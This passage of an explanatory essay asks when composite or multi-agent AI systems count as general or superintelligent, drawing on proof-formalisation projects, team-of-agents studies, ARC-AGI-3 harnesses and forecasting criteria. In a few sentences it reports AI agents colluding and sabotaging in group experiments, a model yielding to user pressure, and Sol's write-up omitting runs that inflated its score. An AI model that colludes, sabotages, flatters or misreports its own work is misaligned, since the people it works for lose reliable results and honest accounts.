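- Persistence keeps a record of commitments, reasons and contradictions, so that the system can undo a mistake.
- Governance coordinates several agents and decides whether to answer, revise or refuse.

A small experiment illustrates anchoring. Chang gave models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model that Chang tested switched from 5 to 11. Chang explains this by giving each possible interpretation a score:

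S = ρ<sub>d</sub> − d<sub>r</sub> − γ log k

Here ρ<sub>d</sub> is how strongly the examples support the interpretation, d<sub>r</sub> is how unstable the answer is under small changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for each added example. The model follows the interpretation with the highest score. Support eventually levels off while the penalty keeps rising, so beyond some point adding examples makes the answer worse. An orchestrator that passes every available result to every part could have the same problem.

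The experiment shows that a little context can redirect a model's abilities, but not that those abilities are sufficient for AGI when well directed. Chang also argues that training models to reason at length doesn't supply the missing layer, because such models still give in to pressure from users. GPT-5.1 did so in 11.4% of cases in Chang's tests. That is a weakness, but people also give in to pressure, and a model that sometimes fails to check its reasoning may still have some ability to check it.

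Chang considers the language model necessary because deliberate control needs a rich store of patterns to work with. An excellent coordination layer would therefore add little to the range of System A's four specialists. It could help System B much more, because System B's language model already has the range but may use it unreliably.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Errors compound between parts much as they do between the steps of a single model's work. Suppose a task goes through five parts in turn, and each does its job correctly 95% of the time. Between them are four hand-offs, such as converting one part's output into the next part's input, and each succeeds 90% of the time. If failures are independent and any failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

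0.95<sup>5</sup> × 0.90<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.774 × 0.656 ≈ 0.51

The system finishes about 51% of its tasks, though every part looks reliable in its own tests. Perfect hand-offs would raise this to 77%, compared with 66% for perfect parts, so in this example the builders would gain more by improving the hand-offs.

Checking and retrying can help much more than either. The table assumes that a check never rejects correct work and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

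| Policy | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51% |
| Check the final result perfectly, and repeat the whole chain once if it is wrong | 76% |
| Check every step perfectly, and repeat a failed step once | 95% |
| Check every step, catch 80% of failures, and repeat once | 84% |
| Check every step, catch 80% of failures, and repeat as often as needed | 87% |

Checking each step works much better than checking only at the end, because it catches early mistakes before they waste later work. The last two rows show that the quality of the check limits how much retrying can help. If a fifth of failures go unnoticed, unlimited retries add only three percentage points to what a single retry achieves.

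Retrying also helps only when failures are random. A part that lacks a necessary ability will keep failing, however often the orchestrator retries it. If half of the failures in this chain were permanent, the system could finish only about 72% of tasks, even with perfect checks and unlimited retries. A different kind of part might succeed where the first failed, which is a good reason to include distinct specialists in a composite system.

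### Teams of agents against single agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents have produced both large gains and large losses. In June 2025, Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed to use more might partly match it.

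Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same tools and similar token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a central coordinator, in others the agents talked directly to each other, and in others they worked independently. The effect depended heavily on the task:

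| Type of task | Effect of a team, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better with a central coordinator |
| Searching the web | 9.2% better when agents talked directly, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a game | 39–70% worse with every team structure |

Agents can work on separate parts of a financial analysis at the same time, such as revenue and costs. In the planning task, each step changes what the next one requires, so agents that divide the work must keep explaining the situation to each other. This uses tokens that a single agent would spend on the problem.

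Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4, which is consistent with checking reducing errors. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better. The main comparisons also used teams built from the same model, so they measure the effect of teamwork more than the value of combining different specialists.

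Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, compared an elaborate agent with a basic one. They tried the elaborate agent, their most capable, on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. They then tried the basic agent, in which a language model writes a proof, the program Lean checks it, and the model tries again. This agent solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

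Teams can also save time. *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han, 2026) reports on FormaTheoria, a system that translates published proofs into Lean, built by a group led by Tsinghua University researchers. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times faster than running them one after another. It still made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project.

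The structure of a problem limits how much time extra agents can save. One of FormaTheoria's proofs contains 30,298 definitions and statements, and the longest chain of dependencies among them has 458 levels. Agents would have to work through that chain in order, so if every item took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy, and Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents found poor coordination, collusion and sabotage. System B's specialists would cause few such problems, since a structure predictor has no goals of its own. A patchwork of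 agents belonging to different companies would be much more prone to them.

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest achievements of agent teams so far are in formalisation, which means rewriting a human proof so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and generated about six billion output tokens. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

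The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for joint work on formal proofs. Researchers built the platform at Columbia University's DAPLab, which describes its key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Because the same kind of model failed without a shared record and succeeded with one, the result supports Chang's emphasis on persistence, although the platform also sped up compilation and made earlier results easier to find.

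The final Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. Lean checked each proof, so an agent whose proof failed could try again. But an agent could spend days trying to prove a false statement without Lean detecting the problem, so the agents also reviewed each other's statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a review from the final day in which one agent approved a statement after arguing that it held in a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. Both agents ran on the same model, so a second attempt can catch a mistake even when both agents have the same abilities.

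Three months after the original run, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers worked with ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the original run, and their proof was a seventh as long.

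This weakens the case for a specially designed coordination layer, since a newer model organised the work with general tools. But the team still had a hierarchy, a shared record and Lean's checks. It also started with 60 statements that outlined the proof and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so we can't tell from the two runs how much of the improvement came from having more agents, a better model or a head start.

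### Formalising the classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, which shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

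People gave this project more direction than Anthropic gave the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) shows the plan the agents received at the start, which contained 108 milestones. The system worked through about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (Huxiu, 2026).

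The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published proof. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Huxiu reports that the agents found a counterexample to a crucial claim. The repair needed a new theorem, so translating the proof led to some original mathematics, though with help from two human experts on the classification.

### Copies or specialists

The Fermat project joined copies of one general model, which Anthropic describes as a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. All 1,000 agents in the later run used an early version of Fable 5.2. The agents had different tasks and roles, but all had the same abilities. The project is good evidence that a general model can achieve more in a large team, which supports the multi-agent route that Genewein and colleagues describe, but it did not test whether joining narrow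 systems produces a general one.

The makeup of Axiom's team of agents is less certain. Huxiu identifies the system as AxiomProver, which Axiom has called a "multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". ZenML's summary of AxiomProver describes several off-the-shelf general models that receive further training. If the 24-day run used that design, its agents were partly specialised, but all in the same subject, so joining them would have made the system stronger at mathematics without extending it to other fields.

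This kind of work may not require specialised training. *Ax-Prover* (2025), which describes a different system from AxiomProver, gave general language models access to Lean's tools without training them to write proofs. On new problems in abstract algebra and quantum theory, the resulting system largely outperformed those it was compared with, including specialised provers, which had trouble with unfamiliar subjects.

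Both formalisation projects nevertheless depended on one true specialist, Lean's proof checker. It isn't a learned model and can only check proofs, but it does so far more reliably than any person or language model. This let the agents hand thousands of results to one another without passing on errors. System B could verify the mathematical steps in its answers in the same way if its theorem prover comes with such a checker. Its Go player, structure predictor and weather forecaster offer no comparable way to verify a housing policy or a legal argument.

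## When a set of parts counts as one system

Anthropic's second Fermat run used 1,000 agents with the same weights, a shared database and one goal. System A's four specialists share only a switch. A definition that applies to "a system" or "an intellect" needs a way to decide whether either of these is a single thing, and most definitions of superintelligence don't provide one. Bostrom addressed this, but his answer changed between 1997 and 2014.

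### Companies, networks and collectives

Bostrom's 1997 paper leaves open what a superintelligence might be made of. It could be a digital computer, a culture of brain tissue or "an ensemble of networked computers", so a system with many parts can qualify. But Bostrom rules out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because, although they can do things no individual can, they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

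The conversation problem is a gap in performance that better organisation could fill. If a company had a spokesperson with instant access to everything its employees knew, people could talk to the company much as they talk to a person. System B's language model does a similar job for its four specialists. The claim that companies aren't intellects is harder to assess, because Bostrom doesn't explain what makes something an intellect. Networked computers and companies both consist of parts that send each other messages, so something else must distinguish them, perhaps how closely the parts are connected.

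In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom adds that a collective whose members became increasingly integrated might eventually become a single mind.

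Both positions exclude the companies that exist today. The 1997 paper does so explicitly, and the 2014 standard requires a collective superintelligence to outstrip current cognitive systems, which include those companies. The positions differ over MegaEarth, whose scientists would far surpass ours at physics. The 1997 paper would exclude them because nobody could hold a conversation with all of them, and they would be no more of an intellect than our own scientific community. The 2014 book could include them. Bostrom seems to have relaxed the requirement that a system be one intellect, making it a matter of degree.

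The change doesn't help System A. A Go player is hardly a small intellect, and four narrow domains are not many general ones.

### Whether narrow skills add up to intelligence

Bostrom's collectives are made of minds. The claim that a very large collection of narrow programs could be intelligent is more controversial. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue against it in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, because they distinguish capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator is capable because it contains many efficient methods for doing arithmetic, but it cannot notice that two of them are similar or adapt one to a new task.

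Krakauer and colleagues take intelligence to mean solving a broad range of problems with a few ideas. It depends on "coarse-graining", or replacing a detailed description with a shorter one that still makes good predictions. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking any molecules. Physicists carried another coarse-grained idea, the inverse square law, by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues say that a gifted mathematician, who does "more with less", is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", which does more with more.

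System A closely fits their description of calculators. A full account of what it can do needs a separate entry for each specialist, and every new ability adds another. What the Go player has learned does not shorten the entry on protein structures.

A single network might not meet the standard either. Researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues note that a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. If that is right, a single network can still be a collection of separate rules, so merging the weights of several specialists would not by itself produce intelligence as Krakauer and colleagues define it.

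In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that their standard would exclude most human thinking. The main evidence is a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Beforehand, they had read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups and sending them along different roads. In one version, where the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another version without a hint, 35–43% succeeded.

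Kilov adds evidence that expert skill is narrow:

- Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their results on a surgical simulator. Only earlier experience with that simulator did.
- Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases.
- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.
- Chess experts lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stood at random.
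- The more expert bridge players were, the harder they found it to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.

Kilov concludes that people are intelligent mainly because they have stored up many specialised responses. If that counts as intelligence in people, it must also count as intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", an artificial system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles. Such a system would be a general intelligence, and Kilov suggests that the gradual accumulation of narrow abilities may already be producing one.

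The fortress experiment supports this conclusion less than it first appears to. With only 15 people, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. More importantly, when the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one version, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. Most people could therefore apply a military idea to medicine once they knew it was relevant, whereas System A's structure predictor could not use an idea from Go whatever hint it was given.

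A hint is also only a few words long, and Krakauer and colleagues treat the ability to reorganise one's thinking after a few words as a mark of human intelligence. They describe research in which people and monkeys learned sets of paired symbols by trial and error, and their brains came to represent the hidden context that determined which pairs applied. People who were given a spoken explanation could form the same representation within minutes. Another of Kilov's examples is better evidence against Krakauer and colleagues. Students learned to solve one problem with the least common multiple, then tried others with the same structure. Only 50–68% succeeded even after the experimenters had told them exactly which numbers matched, so many knew which idea to use but still couldn't apply it.

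The findings about experts show that skill at the highest level transfers badly, but not that a person consists only of such skills. The neurologist who misdiagnoses a heart condition can still follow a recipe, calm a frightened patient and, with a few years of training, become a cardiologist. A collection of finished modules has nothing that could do the retraining. Kilov accepts that people carry abstract ideas from one domain to another, and says they usually do this by building up knowledge of the new domain. Building up that knowledge requires learning, which System A can't do.

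Kilov also suggests that scientists who find one unifying idea after another may just be lucky, like people who happen to toss many heads. Kilov says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 207, which makes impressive streaks even easier to explain by luck. But luck could explain who found the inverse square law without explaining why the law applied to so many things.

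Kilov's argument is stronger against definitions of superintelligence than against Krakauer and colleagues. Good's definition, for example, depends only on what a machine can do, so an archipelago of modules that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would qualify. The modules would have to cover new activities as well as familiar ones, and a person or a machine would have to build them.

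### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a way to produce new modules as people need them. Each module is an AI service that performs a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI services could also do the tasks involved in developing AI systems, such as collecting data, choosing a design and testing the result. The services are comprehensive when together they can develop a new service for practically any task that people want done. Drexler locates general intelligence in this ability to develop new services, not in any one service.

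System A is not comprehensive in this sense, but its builders could add a development service. When a user described a new board game, that service could train a new player through self-play, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, and add a rule to the switch. The system could then do something a fixed list of specialists can't. It would still fail the chemist's request about enzymes unless another service divided up the work and combined the results. A system with that service would be hard to distinguish from System B.

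When services are trained separately, a service for contract law can't build on what a service for tax law has learned unless the developers arrange it. A general model trained on both subjects already has that knowledge in one place. Training also takes time, so a collection of services might eventually handle every kind of task and still be slow to handle a new one.

Comprehensive AI Services could in principle meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, which concerns performance. It would fit the definition in Bostrom's 1997 paper less well, for much the same reason that companies do not fit it.

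### Groups that reason as one

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives a more exact account of when a group is a single agent. It defines an agent as anything with representations of how the world is, motivations about how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that watches cylinders on a table and sets upright any that fall over. A group can meet the same conditions, but only if its views are reasonably consistent, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

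Suppose System B's builders add three language models that vote on one of the chemist's enzymes. The enzyme is suitable if and only if its pocket is large enough and it stays stable when heated.

| | Pocket large enough? | Stable when heated? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can always give consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

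A group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the conclusion from those votes. The three models together would then classify the enzyme as suitable, although two of them individually classify it as unsuitable. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, because the group's view can differ from what most of its members think.

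System B's language model combines all the results into one view, so the system needs no vote. System A has no view as a whole, because its specialists answer different questions and nothing in the system compares their answers.

Being one agent doesn't require much intelligence, as the robot with the cylinders shows. A system may also be highly intelligent without being one agent, since Drexler's services could be extremely capable without having a single set of motivations. List and Pettit's account can therefore help decide whether a system can hold a position and act on it, but it can't replace a measure of ability.

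### Copies of one model

Many copies of one AI are more plausibly one system than a mixed group of specialists is, because the copies can directly share what they learn. During training, each copy calculates how its weights should change based on its own experience. As Genewein and colleagues point out, identical copies can average these changes, so that every copy benefits from what the others experienced. AlphaGo and AlphaFold can't do this because their weights don't correspond to each other.

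Genewein and colleagues describe three forms that a society of superintelligent AIs might take. One is a huge collective of nearly identical agents that share knowledge continuously. Another is a changing market of very different specialists and generalists. In the third, digital minds inhabit a virtual world and keep improving it. The paper's definition of ASI doesn't specify how much the millions of instances in a single ASI would need to have in common.

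The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computing by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, there would be enough computing to run ten billion copies of today's AI systems for every copy running now, which is more than the number of people alive.

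In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project, imagined a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He said this would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything, because the copies of each AI would have the same values.

This way of counting makes sense for working out whose values control the future. It is less useful for predicting whether the copies will work well together. Two copies of a model can have opposing tasks, for example if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents found sabotage as well as poor coordination. Kokotajlo's reasoning also doesn't apply to System A, whose four parts come from separate training runs and have no values in common.

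The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic increases in capability. The planning task on which every team did worse than a single agent supports this view. The Fermat project is evidence against it, though only for work that agents can divide into pieces and check by computer.

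### Four tests of unity

These accounts suggest four features that could make a set of parts into one system.

Shared memory means that each part's results are available to the others. System B has this while it works on a request, because the language model keeps every specialist's result in its context and can pass it on. But shared memory is not enough by itself to make the parts one system, since two rival law firms may search the same public records every day and still be separate firms.

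Transfer between domains means that getting better at one thing makes the system better at another. Builders could test for it by improving one part and checking whether performance changes elsewhere. A better structure predictor would improve System B's advice on enzymes, because the language model uses the predicted structures, but it would not improve B's weather forecasts. Krakauer and colleagues care most about transfer, but Kilov's evidence that people often don't show it either is a reason not to demand too much of it.

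Common goals are a more complicated test. System A's Go player tries to win and its theorem prover tries to complete a proof, and neither contributes to the other's work. System B's specialists serve the user's request without any awareness of it, much as a calculator serves an accountant. However, separate systems can share a goal, as when rival laboratories try to cure the same disease, and a single system can have competing goals, as when a person wants both to save money and to buy a boat.

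The last test is whether the system can explain its own work. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses a version of this test to decide whether a system is "unified". System B could tell the chemist which specialists it called and how it compared the pockets, but not why the structure predictor put an atom in a particular place. People can't explain how they recognise a face either, so this gap shouldn't disqualify B. A bigger problem is that an explanation can be fluent and wrong. In Epoch's test of AI research, Sol's write-up left out the repeated training runs that had inflated its score.

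| Test | System A | System B | A company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | No | Yes, during a request | Partly, through records and meetings |
| Transfer between domains | No | Only within the language model | Partly, as staff learn from each other |
| Common goals | No | Yes, from the user's request | Partly, since staff also have their own |
| Explaining its own work | No | Its plan, but not the specialists' results | Yes, though slowly |

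System A fails every test. System B does about as well as a company, so anyone who accepts B as one system on these grounds needs another reason to deny that a company is one. One possible reason is speed, since B can answer for all its parts within seconds or minutes. A simpler reason to exclude companies from ASI is that they consist largely of people and are therefore not artificial.

A definition of ASI that covers virtually all tasks, including combined ones, does not need a separate requirement of unity to exclude a much larger version of System A. Suppose System A's switch led to a million specialists, one for every task anyone had thought to list, each better than any human. The system would still fail at requests that combine tasks, such as the chemist's. A million tasks form about 500 billion pairs, and although most of the pairs are useless, much ordinary work combines tasks in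 this way. The separate requirement matters more when a test presents each ability on its own, as most of the AGI Score does.

### What belongs to GPT-6 Astra

An examiner can change a system's measured ability by drawing its boundary differently, without adding a specialist. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then reach that goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that succeeds only after long trial and error gets little credit.

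A harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, is the software around a model. It sets which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize, which created the games, ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

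| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two results people usually compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different levels of effort. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Once Astra could keep its reasoning, effort hardly mattered, and a run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

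An earlier experiment shows why memory has such a large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost track of what it had already tried. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

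Neither experiment changed the model's weights or gave it a new skill. The harness only determined how much of its earlier thinking the model could use. Under the old official harness, Sol was like a series of players who each make one move and leave a short note for the next, while the better harness made it one continuous player.

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and that a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies. OpenAI replies that its own settings match how people actually use its models. Both harnesses are reasonable, but the higher score seems to be the better measure of what Astra can do. The preserved reasoning is Astra's own work, and nobody would test a person by erasing most of their thoughts after every move. The standard harness is more useful for testing how well a model chooses what to write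 down. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%, and readers need to know which harness produced it.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote the programs itself while playing, so they belong to Astra more clearly than System B's structure predictor belongs to B's language model, which did not help make the predictor.

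Astra's play also bears on the dispute about doing more with less. It reduced the games to a compact notation of its own for objects, rules and plans. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median for people who finished the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. This looks much more like compression than a collection of calculators. But Krakauer and colleagues also require intelligence to use little energy, and Astra does badly on that measure. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, but estimates that the electricity equivalent of their brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

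A comparison with people also has to specify which tools count as part of the human side. Kilov describes a 1998 chess match in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent could both use computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers handled the tactical calculation, which had been a large part of his advantage. Similarly, System B might easily beat a biologist without AlphaFold at predicting protein structures but have no advantage over a biologist who can use it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010.

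### Testing Astra against definitions of AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

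The society therefore compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers can't explain. Others involve making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, doing a human job, playing Atari games and driving a car. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

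Astra's published results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. ARC Prize had already declined to call Astra an AGI based on its ARC-AGI-3 results, because the games in that test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Walsh, an expert quoted by Information Age, said the games measure only a "very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

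The AGI Society's most useful warning is that abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The warning concerns OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which the company disclosed within days of the two statements. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The same caution applies to the society's own table, which relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test.

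OpenAI could join the two models behind one interface and fairly credit the composite system with both the discovery and the verification. But it would be a different system from Astra, with its own costs and ways of failing, and its builders would have to test it as a whole before claiming that it had the combined strengths of its parts.

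## How forecasting questions and expert surveys set the threshold

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether it came true. Whoever writes them has to choose the tasks, the comparison group and the judges years before the systems exist. Some writers also decide whether a collection of specialised parts may count as superintelligence.

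### Four tests for weakly general AI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened a question about a modest form of AGI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system has to pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Turing test: hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people.
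- Winograd schemas: work out what a pronoun refers to, with at least 90% accuracy. In "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" is the jug. If the last word is "low", it is the cupboard.
- SAT mathematics: match the 75th percentile of students on an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
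- Montezuma's Revenge: learn this old Atari game from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

Under these tests, whether a system counts as "general" depends on four results that anyone could observe. For example, the tests measure quick learning by limiting play time to 100 hours, which is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games in 2020, needed billions of frames.

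However, two of the tests have become awkward to apply. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise a comparable one and recruit judges. A judge could also easily unmask a chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, and the refusal would reflect company policy more than any lack of ability. Metaculus asked about this test in a separate question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, on which 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance. In December 2024 the question was closed but not yet resolved.

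The SAT condition restricts what a developer may include in a language model's training data, and developers have no reason to follow it. One trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, guessed that every current language model had been trained on SAT questions, and that nobody would remove them to satisfy "some Metaculus criteria". On a strict reading, a model that proves new theorems could fail to qualify because its training data included too many SAT exams.

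According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The question requires a single system to pass all four tests. Counting passes from different models probably matters little here, since each later model should keep most of its predecessor's abilities, but the count leaves out the limit on SAT training data.

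The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 does not qualify. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman suggested people may later date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra, perhaps to that model. In that remark, he did not mention Montezuma's Revenge or any of the other tests.

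In October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The first of those dates has passed, but a date that early could still be correct, because the official date is the day a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judges only agree later that it qualifies.

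### What the "unified" clause excludes

The criteria also require the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. According to a note in brackets, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tests, not to add a test of introspection.

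Without this clause, the question might have resolved years ago. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer through its screen, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. It points mainly to GPT-3, which was good with language, and Agent57, which was good at Atari games. The essay attributes the delay to the requirement for a unified system and the limit on play time. Connecting GPT-3 to Agent57 with a switch would have produced a system with both sets of abilities, but the clause was written to exclude such systems.

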